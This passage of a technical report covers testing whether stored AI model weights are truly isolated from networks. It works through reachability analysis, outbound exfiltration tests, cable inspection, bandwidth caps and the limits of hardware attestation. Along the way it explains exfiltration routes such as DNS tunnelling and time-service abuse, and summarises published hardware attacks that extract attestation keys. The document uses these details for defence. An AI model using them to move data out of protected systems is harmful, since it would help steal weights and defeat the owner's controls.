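A buyer with access to the equipment can test the separation and have its assessor open the cabinet, rather than rely on published statements. If a tester on the storage server reaches the internet, a connection exists, even if the vendor has said otherwise. Failing to reach it shows only that the paths and protocols the tester tried didn't work at the time of the test.

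Testing every possible network connection isn't practical. There are about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet address system, and each has 65,536 ports for each of the two main transport protocols, TCP and UDP. At a million packets a second, one server would need about 18 years to try every combination once, and an administrator could make the results out of date the next day by adding a firewall rule. A buyer should therefore combine checks that miss different things.

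### Listing every way out

The assessor first needs a list of every network port, USB port and wireless component on each machine, including the management controller's network port. The list should also name everyone with administrator rights, including on the switches, and where they can log in from.

Companies that handle payment cards have tested this kind of separation for years. Under the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, a company can reduce its scope, the set of systems it has to secure and assess, by separating other systems from its card data. It therefore has a reason to overstate the separation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) advises companies to assume that every system is in scope until they have verified otherwise. It counts USB links and data sent over power lines as physical connections, and warns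 that virtual machines on one host share equipment that could connect them. It also describes a common attack pattern in which attackers break into a system the company had ruled out of scope, then move from there to the card data.

A buyer of a weight store can likewise treat every device in the building as connected to the weights until someone shows that it isn't.

### Computing the permitted paths

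Reachability analysis works out which paths a network's configuration permits, without sending any packets. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) represents a packet's header, which includes its addresses and type, as a string of ones and zeros, with an *x* wherever a bit can be either. One such string can stand for billions of packets. The software starts with every packet the source could send and follows them through each switch and firewall, removing the ones each device drops. Any packets left at the destination can get through.

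Suppose the firewall in the four-server cluster has three rules and applies the first one that matches. Addresses on the weight side start with 10.0.10, and office addresses start with 10.0.20.

| Rule | From | To | Traffic | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.255.255 | Internet | Web | Allow |
| 2 | 10.0.10.0 to 10.0.10.255 | Internet | Any | Drop |
| 3 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Any | Drop |

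The administrator meant rule 1 for the office but typed too wide a range. If *Mᵢ* is the set of packets that rule *i* matches, the rule decides only the packets that no earlier rule has matched:

*Mᵢ* − (*M*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Mᵢ*₋₁)

For the storage server, at 10.0.10.5, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with every packet that 10.0.10.5 could send to the internet.
2. Rule 1 matches the web traffic among them and lets it out.
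3. Rule 2 matches everything that remains and drops it.
4. The storage server can therefore send web traffic to any address on the internet.

Rule 2 doesn't prevent this, though it appears to, because rule 1 applies first. If the administrator moves rule 2 to the top, it catches all traffic from the weight side and closes the path. The storage server's own settings give it no route to the internet, but the analysis should assume that an intruder would add one.

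A quick manual test would probably miss the mistake. The usual tool is ping, but ping packets aren't web traffic, so rule 2 would drop them and the server would appear isolated. *Network Services Anomalies in NFV* (2022), a survey of network faults, describes a tool called ATPG that generates the smallest set of test packets that uses every forwarding rule. Such a set could also miss the mistake, because an office web request, a ping from the storage server and an office email would together use all three rules, and each would get the result the administrator expects.

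The analysis is also fast. Kazemian and colleagues' software modeled Stanford University's backbone network in about two and a half minutes, then took 13 seconds to check whether one part could reach another. The company could easily run it before every firewall change.

#### What the analysis assumes

A clean result covers only the equipment on the list. The software can't find a path through a cable or a management network that nobody entered. Kazemian and colleagues also note that it works on snapshots, so it detects only problems that last longer than the interval between them.

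The firewall, with its rules in the right order, stops the storage server from contacting the internet directly, but the server might still copy files to an office backup machine that has internet access. *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (2016) distinguishes simple isolation, in which a machine never receives packets from a given server, from data isolation, in which it can't get that server's data even through an intermediary such as a cache. A buyer needs data isolation, so the assessor should repeat the analysis from every machine the storage server can reach, then from every machine those can reach, until no new machines appear.

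The model of each device may also be wrong or incomplete. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Batfish, a widely used analysis tool, couldn't read any of 1,500 configurations from routers in service because they used features it didn't support. Most of the team works at Google, whose network is far more complex than a rack of servers, and they were arguing for an alternative, which is to run the makers' own router software in an emulator and analyse the forwarding tables it produces. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), who develop Batfish, have also found accuracy difficult, and trace most modelling errors to the variety of configuration features and undocumented interactions among them.

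A company with one firewall and a few switches should have an easier time. A tool that rejects a file is also less dangerous than one that misreads it and reports that no path exists.

#### In a rented cloud account

A developer that rents cloud machines can test the separation with the provider's tools. AWS's *Reachability Analyzer* (2026) describes a tool that checks one source and destination at a time and shows either the shortest permitted path or something that blocks the traffic. Another tool searches for every path that fits a description, such as any path from the weight servers to the internet.

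*How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), a draft guide for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, lists what Network Access Analyzer leaves out. The tool covers only TCP and UDP over IPv4, so it wouldn't show a route out over the newer IPv6. It doesn't report paths through other accounts or regions, through AWS's dedicated lines to customers' premises, or through traffic mirroring, which copies packets to another destination. It returns a representative set of paths and may not list them all. It also ignores the rules in network firewalls, so some of the paths it lists may be blocked in practice.

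Settings inside a machine can also affect whether traffic gets through. In a forum exchange, *why ping works but reachability analyzer does not for strongswan*, a ping crossed a connection that the analyser couldn't confirm. The machine was running its own software for encrypted links, and the analyser reads only the cloud network's settings. The developer should therefore also test with real traffic.

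### Trying to get data out

For an outbound test, the tester needs a server outside the boundary that records everything it receives. Without one, the tester might see no reply and conclude that the packet never left, when the firewall had let it out and blocked only the reply. A thief could still send data out through such a firewall, because some transfers don't need a reply.

The tester should also have full administrator rights on the machines inside, because an intruder might. The PCI Security Standards Council sets a similar standard for payment card data. It counts a system as properly separated only if someone who had taken it over still couldn't affect the security of that data. Its guidance mostly concerns attackers getting in from systems outside the protected area. A weight store also needs outbound tests, because the thief may be an employee or a program already inside.

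The tester tries to reach an outside server from each machine on the weight side, using web traffic, email, remote login, ping and a sample of other ports, over both IPv4 and IPv6. Before trusting the results, the tester should open a path for a minute and check that the server records the traffic, because a broken test would otherwise look the same as an isolated network.

#### Name lookups and time services

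Computers use name servers to turn names such as example.com into addresses. If an internal name server has no record of a name, it usually forwards the query to a name server on the internet. An intruder on the storage server can put stolen data in a name, such as *k7f3q.thief.example*, and look it up. The internal name server forwards the query, and the owner of thief.example reads the data. A firewall rule that blocks the storage server from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the storage server never contacts the internet directly.

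A single DNS lookup can carry about 140 bytes out of the network. At 100 lookups a second, a terabyte would take more than two years to send, but a 32-byte encryption key fits in one lookup. To test whether lookups can get out, the tester looks up a made-up name under a domain they own and checks whether the query reaches that domain's name server. For a small weight zone, the simplest remedy is to disable DNS lookups and give each machine a fixed list of names and addresses.

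Time services carry less risk if machines get the time from an internal server, which answers from its own clock and doesn't pass clients' messages on. But some administrators let every machine ask the internet for the time over UDP port 123. An intruder can send anything through that port, so the tester should try sending other data through it as well as a real time request.

#### Recording what crosses the boundary

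A network tap copies everything passing through a cable. The assessor can put one on each line that crosses the boundary and compare the recording with the list of permitted connections. Every packet should match an entry on the list, and the vendor should explain any that don't. Even if the contents are encrypted, the recording shows the addresses, times and volumes.

Most switches can also copy traffic to a spare port, but an intruder who controls the switch can leave packets out of the copy. A tap avoids that problem.

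A week of recording should include the weekly backup but may miss a monthly licence check, and would probably miss malware that contacts its owner once a month. A tap records only the line it is on, so it won't capture traffic on an unlisted line.

### Running with the outside line unplugged

An on-premises buyer can test for outside dependencies by unplugging the internet cable and continuing to use the model. Anything that stops working depended on the connection, and the buyer learns this before an emergency. Common examples are licence checks, name lookups and logins that rely on an outside service.

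If everything keeps working with the known line unplugged, the buyer knows that the system doesn't need the internet, but not that it is disconnected from it. While the line is still unplugged, the buyer can ask the vendor's support desk what it can see of the system. If the desk can read out today's temperature readings, there is another line. The assessor can also look for radio signals during the test, because some equipment switches to a mobile-phone connection when its main line fails.

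The run should last longer than the longest renewal period the vendor has disclosed. If the licence checks in every 30 days, a week-long test cannot show whether the software still works on day 31. Staff should also switch every machine fully off and on again, because running software may hold saved data that it would need to fetch again after a restart.

The tap should be running when the buyer reconnects the line, because some software stores usage reports while offline and sends them as soon as it can. The buyer can then see what the product normally sends to its vendor.

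### Following the cables

In a physical inspection, the assessor should examine the equipment before looking at the drawing, because someone who starts from the drawing tends to confirm the cables it shows and overlook any it omits. Each port on each device should be connected to something on the drawing, blocked, or empty with a numbered seal. To trace a cable that runs into a wall, the assessor can put a signal on one end and find the other end with a detector.

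The count has to include equipment that people don't think of as computers. Many power strips for server racks have a network port so staff can switch sockets on and off remotely, and battery units often have one too.

#### Management controllers

A server's management controller can still be connected to the network when its own port is empty. On many servers the controller can share one of the main network ports, and some models start sharing automatically when the controller's port has no cable. The assessor should turn sharing off in the server's settings and then check the network switch, which lists the hardware addresses detected on each port. A second address on a server's port may belong to the controller.

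#### Wireless parts

The assessor opens each machine and compares its contents with the maker's parts list, looking for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile-phone modules. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues lets an operator remove or disable wireless parts. A buyer should insist on removal, because an inspector can confirm it by looking.

A radio survey can find transmitters that a visual search misses. The assessor measures radio signals near the rack with a spectrum analyser, which displays them by frequency, and compares the readings with those taken when the rack was off. But a two-hour survey has about an 8% chance of catching a device that transmits for a few seconds once a day at a random time. The results are also hard to interpret in an office full of phones.

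Neither check is likely to find a tiny transmitter inside a plug or a circuit board. For critical hardware, Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. Most buyers can't do these tests themselves, but they can ask whether the supplier has.

#### The direction of a diode

For an optical diode, the assessor first establishes which side the weights are on. They then use an optical power meter to check that light leaves the sending side and that none leaves the receiving side, even while the machine there is trying to transmit. The light is usually invisible and can damage the eyes, so nobody should look into the fibre. Finally, the assessor tries to send a file each way and confirms that only the file sent in the permitted direction arrives.

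Some makers seal the single fibre inside a box that has ordinary two-way sockets on the outside. An assessor who can't open the box without voiding its certificate has to rely on the file test and the certificate. Whether or not they can open the box, they should also check that no other cable connects the machines on the two sides.

### Checking a bandwidth cap from outside

A vendor might let an outsider check its bandwidth cap without showing them the rest of its network. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested a similar arrangement, but to let an AI developer prove that it was only running models and not training new ones. Training requires far more traffic between machines. The outsider proposes a limit, and the developer installs the outsider's monitoring software and vouches that it covers every link. The outsider then checks the software's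 reports.

They built this on two machines with two GPUs each. It worked, but they call the software-only version "trivially spoofable" because the developer controls the equipment that takes the measurements. Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so a burst between readings could fail to trigger the alarm for speeds above 1 megabyte per second. A second alarm, for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, would catch larger bursts. The monitor didn't cover management networks.

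These alarm thresholds would be too high for a weight store. A thief who sent slightly less than 2 gigabytes an hour would average under 0.56 megabytes per second, stay below both limits and have a terabyte in about three weeks. A hard cap works regardless of the time between readings, because the line can never exceed it.

To check a hardware cap, an outsider needs to establish four things:

- **Every line out goes through it.** This requires tracing the cables, including those of the management network.
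- **The device can't go faster.** Many converters support several speeds and let software choose between them. The assessor should look up the maximum speed of the chip inside, not the current setting, and then try to raise it with administrator rights.
- **It holds under load.** Several machines send data at once, and the outsider measures the total with their own counter at the far end. The data should be random, because a device that compresses traffic could carry an ordinary text file faster than its rated speed.
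- **Nobody has replaced it since.** A numbered seal helps, and so does leaving the outsider's counter in place.

The counter needs to measure only volume, so the traffic can stay encrypted, which removes one of the better reasons a vendor might have for refusing it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin make the same point about encryption in favour of their method.

### An acceptance test for one rack

Suppose the four-server company has replaced its old cluster with a supplier's rack. The rack contains the same four kinds of server, one switch for the weight side, and another for management. An administrator's terminal in the same locked room plugs into the management switch. The only data line leaving the room runs from the gateway to the office through the 19,200-bit-per-second converter described earlier. The converter carries 1,920 bytes per second because this kind of line uses ten bits for each byte.

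The supplier claims that this is the only line out, that nobody can make it faster and that the model runs without the internet. Under the contract, the company pays the last instalment only if the rack passes every step below.

| Step | What the assessor does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ports and cables | Follows every cable from every device, including power strips | All ports are on the drawing, blocked or sealed; only the converter's line and plain power cables leave the room |
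| 2. Parts | Opens each machine and checks its controller settings | No wireless parts; controllers use only the management switch |
| 3. Permitted paths | Runs reachability analysis from every machine | The only path out is from the gateway to one named office server, on one port |
| 4. Outbound attempts | Tries to get out from every machine with administrator rights, including name lookups and time requests | Only the permitted service crosses; a path opened on purpose shows up in the record |
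| 5. Cap | Tries to raise the speed, then sends 10 megabytes of random data from two machines at once | The speed can't go up; the data takes at least 85 minutes |
| 6. Disconnected run | Plugs the converter's line into one laptop instead of the office network for 35 days and restarts every machine from cold | The model answers from the laptop throughout; the supplier can see nothing |
| 7. Recording | Taps the line throughout step 6 | Every packet belongs to the permitted service |
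| 8. Record | Photographs the rack and notes seal numbers, settings and software versions | Both sides sign the record |

At full speed, 10 megabytes should take about 87 minutes, and the pass mark allows for small clock errors. The disconnected run lasts 35 days because the supplier said its licence renews every 30.

Suppose steps 2 to 7 go well, but in step 1 the assessor finds a network cable from the power strip to the management switch, and another from that switch to the building's energy-monitoring system. The supplier's engineer says the connection only reports electricity use, but it is still a second line out with no cap on it, and it leads to the switch that connects all the servers' management controllers. The outbound attempts did not reveal it because the servers' main operating systems had no connection to the management switch.

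The rack fails, and after the engineer removes the cable, the assessor should repeat the port count, the path analysis and the outbound attempts, this time including the management switch. The assessor should also repeat the disconnected run, because the supplier may have been receiving data through the building's system, or some of the software may have relied on it.

If the rack then passes, the company can say that on the test dates an assessor found one line out of the room, capped at 1,920 bytes per second, and no working path around it. The test doesn't prove that no other path exists, because a transmitter hidden in a circuit board could have gone undetected at every step.

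### What each buyer can check

An on-premises buyer can do nearly all of this. The table separates developers that rent space for their own machines from those that rent cloud machines.

| Check | On-premises buyer | Hosted-service buyer | Developer renting rack space | Developer renting cloud machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ports and accounts | Does it | Asks for a summary | Does it for its own rack | Does it for its own account |
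| Reachability analysis | Does it, if the supplier hands over the settings | Asks for the result | Does it for its own equipment | Does it, within the tool's limits |
| Outbound attempts | Does it | Asks for the result | Does it | Does it |
| Recording at the boundary | Does it | Never sees it | Does it at the edge of the rack | Does it for its virtual network only |
| Disconnected run | Does it | Asks whether the vendor has done one | Does it | Can remove only virtual connections |
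| Cables and controllers | Does it | Asks for an assessor's findings | Does it in the rack, asks about the rest | Never sees them |
| Wireless parts and radio | Does it | Asks for an assessor's findings | Opens its own machines; needs permission for a survey | Never sees them |
| Bandwidth cap | Does it | Asks for the minimum copying time | Does it | Asks the provider |

A vendor normally won't hand over a recording that includes other customers' traffic, and a cloud provider normally won't let an ordinary tenant into the server hall. Negotiated inspection rights and signed evidence from the hardware can fill some of these gaps.

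A buyer of a hosted service can run one small test itself. Some AI services let the model run code in a sandbox, a confined environment on the vendor's machines. If the vendor's terms allow it, the buyer can have that code try to contact a server the buyer owns. If the code connects, any claim that the sandbox has no internet access is false. But the sandbox is usually on a different machine from the weights, so the buyer learns very little about how well the vendor protects them. Scanning the rest of the vendor's network without written permission may be a crime.

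The on-premises buyer's main difficulty is the supplier's software. A supplier of closed weights may refuse to give the buyer administrator rights, since the buyer could use them to copy the model. The buyer's own assessor could then choose which outbound connections to attempt and watch the outside server while the supplier's engineer types the commands. The engineer could cheat, so the buyer should rely more on the cable inspection and the tap, which don't need the supplier's cooperation.

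### Keeping the result current

Networks change after acceptance. For example, someone adds a firewall rule to get a service working and forgets to remove it, or a technician moves a cable to a free port.

In the payment card industry, service providers that separate their card systems from their other systems must try to break through that separation at least every six months and after any change to how it works, according to PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025). Each test must cover all the separation methods in use. The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent. According to WithPCI, a site that reprints the standard, providers with several customers on shared equipment must also test the logical separation between those customers every six months. A buyer of a hosted AI service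 could reasonably ask the vendor for both tests.

The draft SL5 standard also requires tests of whether data can get out, but it leaves the frequency to each organisation.

Six months between tests is long for model weights. If a faulty change is equally likely on any day, it will last three months on average before the next test. With weekly tests, the average falls to three and a half days, which is still far longer than a theft over a fast link would take. Periodic tests therefore can't replace continuous alarms, which should go off when a sealed port becomes active or a setting changes. *Network Services Anomalies in NFV* describes a system called Cloud Radar that monitors configuration changes in virtual networks and detects isolation failures in near real time.

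This would be a reasonable schedule for the company's rack:

| Check | Repeat | Also repeat after |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of settings with the signed record | Daily, by software | Any alarm |
| Reachability analysis | Weekly | Any planned change to a switch or firewall, before it takes effect |
| Outbound attempts | Monthly | New software, or a change to name lookups or time services |
| Ports, cables and seals | Every three months | Any visit by a technician |
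| Bandwidth cap | Every six months | A new converter or a new line |
| Full test by someone independent | Every six months | Any change to how the separation works |
| Disconnected run | Yearly | A new licence or a major new version |

The daily comparison should run from a machine that the rack's administrators don't control. Otherwise, an intruder with an administrator's password could change both the settings and the record. Temporary firewall rules should have an expiry date so that they lapse even if someone forgets to remove them.

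Changes outside the network can also be triggers. If the company moves to a much smaller model, or thieves find better ways to compress one, the converter will still pass its speed test, but the company needs to reassess whether that speed is slow enough. An administrator's departure is another trigger, because that person knows the passwords and where the seals are, and may be the only one who remembers an undocumented cable.

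## What hardware attestation proves about isolation

Most of these tests require physical access to the machines or permissions on them. A hosted-service buyer has neither, but it may be able to check one kind of technical evidence remotely. This evidence is attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what it is running.

Attestation is part of confidential computing, a way of running a program so that even the machine's administrators can't read its data. The processor keeps the program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. On a server this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it also encrypts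 data travelling between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

### From a signed measurement to decrypted weights

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, which is a set of plans other companies can follow to run a closed model in a customer's own building. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, developers usually protect such models by serving them from a cloud, but many customers want to process their data on machines they control.

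Suppose the four-server company licenses a closed model this way. The supplier sends encrypted files, and the company's staff run the servers. The steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* would then work like this:

1. **Preparation.** The supplier builds and signs the software for the confidential virtual machine and encrypts the weights. It puts the decryption key in a key server, with a policy that lists the conditions for releasing it.
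2. **Measurement.** The company starts the virtual machine. The processor measures the software it loads by computing a checksum of it. The GPU reports the state of its own firmware.
3. **Challenge.** A verifier sends the machine a new random number, called a nonce.
4. **Signature.** The machine returns the measurements and the nonce, signed with keys that trace back to the chip makers. The GPU's private key is fused into it at manufacture and never exposed to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
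5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the expected values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware and disabled security features.
6. **Release.** The key server confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

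In short, the key server releases the key only if

(the signatures are valid) ∧ (the nonce is the one just sent) ∧ (the measurements *m* are in the approved set *R*)

and the requester is who it claims to be. The nonce stops anyone from recording a good answer and replaying it later.

The exchange needs little bandwidth. If the evidence is 20 kilobytes, the company's rack could send it over the 1,920-byte-per-second line in about ten seconds. A rack with no outside line can also attest if the verifier and key server are in the same room, but the operator must store NVIDIA's reference values there in advance, as NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* points out.

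#### When the buyer is the one checking

In NVIDIA's architecture, the supplier checks the customer's machine, but a buyer of a hosted service wants to check the vendor's machine and can do so only if the vendor passes on the evidence. The buyer should choose its own nonce and needs to know what the measurements mean. On AMD's processors, the measurement is a 48-byte number. A buyer who can't connect that number to source code learns only whether the software has changed since the last check. The vendor can fix this by publishing code that others can rebuild to get the same number, or by having an outside reviewer vouch for it.

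The buyer's connection also has to end inside the attested machine. Otherwise the vendor could show evidence from one well-configured server and send the buyer's questions to another. *C8s* (2026), a design for running attested services on many machines, addresses this by tying encrypted connections to the attestation.

### A server that attests perfectly while on the internet

Two identical GPU servers could run the same software, one in a locked room with no external network connection and the other connected to the internet. Both would load the same files and therefore produce the same measurements, so the verifier would accept both.

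In terms of probability, if *E* is the evidence the buyer receives, then

odds of isolation after *E* = odds before × P(*E* | isolated) / P(*E* | connected)

Both servers would produce the same evidence, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A buyer who thought there was a 30% chance that the server was isolated should still put the chance at 30% after a perfect attestation.

The connected server is also closer to the normal arrangement. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allow incoming encrypted web traffic from an approved gateway, and outgoing encrypted web traffic to the key server, a software registry and NVIDIA's source of reference values. A local cache can replace the source of reference values. The sample's release policy checks the state of the processor and GPU, and a separate entry lists the permitted connections for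 network operators to set up. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists network connectivity among the things the design doesn't protect.

Attestation still makes the connected server safer. Someone who copies its disk over the internet gets encrypted files. But an intruder who exploits a flaw in the software that answers questions gets inside the protected area, where the weights are decrypted, and can send them out over the internet. The isolated server has no internet connection for the intruder to use.

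Attestation can provide evidence about the network only if the supplier builds firewall rules into the measured software, for example to allow traffic only to a named gateway. The signed measurement would then show that the machine had loaded those rules, and the company's administrators couldn't change them in the software without changing the measurement. This is much better evidence of that one machine's logical separation than a screenshot of a firewall. The separation can still fail if the software has an exploitable flaw, and the measurement doesn't show where the gateway sends the data next.

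| Question | Does attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip with its protections switched on? | Yes, unless someone has stolen a signing key |
| Which software did it load? | Yes |
| Is that software free of flaws? | No |
| What are its cables connected to? | No |
| Where is the machine, and who can touch it? | No |
| Who can reach its management controller? | No |
| Are there other copies of the weights? | No |
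| Has anything changed since it started? | Usually not |

The supplier in the example still has the original, unencrypted weights at its own offices, and the company's evidence doesn't cover them. NVIDIA also states that training and fine-tuning are outside the architecture's scope, so the architecture doesn't cover the checkpoints from those stages.

The last row of the table matters because NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. Suppose a server starts on 1 March and the chip maker withdraws approval of its firmware on 10 March. The server would fail a new check, but it already has the key and may keep running with decrypted weights until someone restarts it. A buyer should ask how often the vendor repeats the check and what happens if a server fails it.

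### What the makers exclude

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against people with privileged access to the platform, including cluster, storage, network and support staff. They shouldn't be able to see the weights or keys through their normal tools. NVIDIA lists these dangers as not covered:

- malicious software from the model provider itself
- flaws in the software that runs the model
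- an application that records customers' requests
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or patterns of memory use
- physical attack

The operator can also switch the machine off or block its network. A buyer should read this page before NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* (2026), which only refers readers to a list of software restrictions.

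The security model excludes physical attack, even though the company that runs the virtual machines usually also owns the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that, under this model, the company is untrusted as the administrator of the software but trusted not to attack the hardware.

Sources disagree on whether confidential mode encrypts the GPU's own memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. According to *C8s*, it does. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that the GPU only controls access to its memory and leaves the weights there unencrypted, because encryption would slow the model too much. Their account is probably right, since it gives an engineering reason and the draft SL5 standard also treats data in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation. A vendor that advertises "encrypted memory" should say whether this includes GPU memory.

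### Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the protections of current Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reports that earlier attacks that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older generation of memory.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for under $1,000, using second-hand parts and skills a hobbyist could have. An earlier estimate for this kind of attack was about $170,000. The attacker must be able to open the server and control its operating system kernel. An account in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack, which presumably doesn't include building the equipment.

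Researchers extracted an Intel signing key from a machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key they could sign false attestations for machines that had no protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran GPU work unprotected while appearing to be in confidential mode.

Extracting a server's signing key is worse than reading that server's memory. If a key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief can buy a server, extract its signing key at home, and use false evidence to request the weights without entering the vendor's building. The main obstacle is then the key server's check on who is asking.

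The attack is also most worrying in the situation NVIDIA's architecture is designed for. The four-server company owns the building, controls the operating system and can take as long as it likes, whereas an attacker in a large cloud data centre would normally need an insider. A supplier whose model cost tens of millions of dollars to train would be relying on the customer's honesty, the contract and any seals on the machines.

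#### The replies

Intel (2025) responded to the research by saying that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't fix current processors with a software update. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD's response to other researchers' report of an attack that needs access to the motherboard, states that the company planned no mitigation because the attack was outside its published threat model. NVIDIA takes effectively the same position in its list of exclusions.

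The processor makers have a fair defence, because they never promised protection against someone who can open the server and work on its hardware. The fault lies partly with companies that told customers these processors removed the need to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues broke several blockchain services that had made this claim.

A fix would also involve a tradeoff between security and memory size. Intel's older design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version gave up some of the older protections to support up to a terabyte. A large model wouldn't fit in the old design, so the change that made confidential computing practical for AI also made it easier to attack. *TEE Anchor*, a proposal from September 2026, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not currently realistic.

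Some leaks don't require opening the server. The TDXRay framework runs on the host machine and traces the memory access patterns of confidential virtual machines on Intel processors. AMD classes these techniques as known and out of scope for its own products, and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

### How current accelerators measure up to the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard requires accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips) that can protect weights even if the host computer is compromised or someone attacks the hardware itself. Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current commercial products have gaps. The table compares their main requirements with what they and NVIDIA say about NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

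| Requirement in the draft | Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|
| An identity key fixed in manufacture, and attestation | NVIDIA says they have both |
| Encryption between accelerators | NVIDIA says yes, for up to eight GPUs |
| The accelerator itself blocks the host from its memory | Depends on the processor's protected environment |
| The accelerator checks that all its code is signed | Depends on the processor's protected environment |
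| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Physical attacks are outside commercial threat models |
| No way to combine approved operations to leak data | No current mechanism |

The third and fourth rows show why TEE.fail also affects GPUs. The GPU relies on the processor for part of its protection, so a thief who defeats the processor doesn't have to attack the GPU.

The last row concerns what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory to a temporary store, and another sends the contents of that store to the host as results. Each is harmless in normal use, but a compromised host could extract the weights by running the two in turn on every block. The draft suggests two remedies. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the developer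 could merge the operations into a few larger programs and verify that none leaks data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it would make the software harder to write.

The draft also calls for continuous attestation with tamper-evident logs, which is stricter than a single check at startup. Its accelerator requirements are separate from its network limits, so a chip that met all the accelerator requirements would still have to sit inside a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They say such features take years to develop, and tell AI developers to approach chip makers while designs are still early.

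### Tying the weights to stated conditions

Companies already sell conditional key release. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list support for its B200 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs with several Intel and AMD processors. Fortanix (2025) announced an on-premises product with NVIDIA in which a hardware security module controls the release of keys. The AI developer Cohere offers an encrypted service on attested hardware, but the service's stated aim, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, is to keep customers' prompts and answers from everyone involved, including Cohere.

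Other ideas are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company now called Irregular, covers both private customer data and private models. It sets out design principles but doesn't show that Anthropic serves Claude this way. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked using confidential computing for weights, code and data as the fourth most important task for the field, which suggests they thought much of it was still to be done.

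Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without confidential computing, partly because it slows models by around 10% to 20%. NVIDIA's test on newer GPUs found that it reduced the amount of text produced by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the load. The test covered one model on one type of server, and NVIDIA has an interest in a low figure. Even so, the slowdown is becoming a weaker excuse for vendors not to offer attestation.

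None of these products makes the key depend on how a machine is connected. *TEE Anchor* comes closest, with a method for verifying which organisation manages a machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. A supplier of weights could go further and put conditions like these in its release policy:

| Extra condition | What it requires | What it helps to stop |
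|---|---|---|
| The request comes from one of 16 listed chips | An inspector records the chips' identities in the room | False evidence from a server the thief bought |
| An inspector's signed report is less than 90 days old | Regular visits | Keys going to a room that nobody has checked lately |
| The key server is reachable only from inside the isolated network | A key server in the same room | Requests from any machine outside, even with false evidence |

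The first two conditions combine attestation with a physical inspection. The inspector confirms that a chip is in a room with one capped line, and attestation later lets a remote buyer confirm that it is still dealing with the same chip. Someone could move the chip or add a cable between visits, so the room still needs seals and alarms.

### When attestation can replace network isolation

Attestation can protect stored copies of the weights in place of network isolation. If an archive is encrypted and only an approved machine can get the key, a thief who copies the archive over the internet can't use it. The operator could reasonably keep such an archive on an ordinary network, but should then isolate the key server much more strictly, because a key is small enough to be stolen even under a bandwidth cap.

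Hardware attestation can also be the better choice for a customer who mainly wants to keep prompts from a cloud provider's administrators. An air gap around the data centre wouldn't stop them, because they work inside the network boundary. The customer still has to accept that the provider could attack the hardware, though a large provider with a reputation to lose is less likely to try than an unknown company renting out a few servers.

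For a running model, attestation only supplements isolation. The weights are decrypted in the GPU, and a flaw in the serving software can expose them while every attestation signature remains valid. A cap on outbound data limits how much an intruder can then take over the network. Isolation matters even more where the person with the machine might steal the weights, or where the expected attacker is a state that can recruit someone with access to the racks.

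A hosted-service vendor that offers attestation as proof of isolation should also be able to tell the buyer the shortest time in which the decrypted weights could leave over the network, and who can open the servers.

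## Certificates, audits and contract terms

A buyer of a hosted service depends, for anything attestation doesn't cover, on people who have been inside the vendor's premises and on the vendor's contractual promises.

### What the common certificates cover

| Evidence | Who sets the scope | What the assessor tests about separation | Period covered | Can a private buyer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
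| SOC 2 report | The vendor | The vendor's own controls, such as its firewall rules | Type 1: one date. Type 2: a past period, usually 3 to 12 months | Usually, under a confidentiality agreement |
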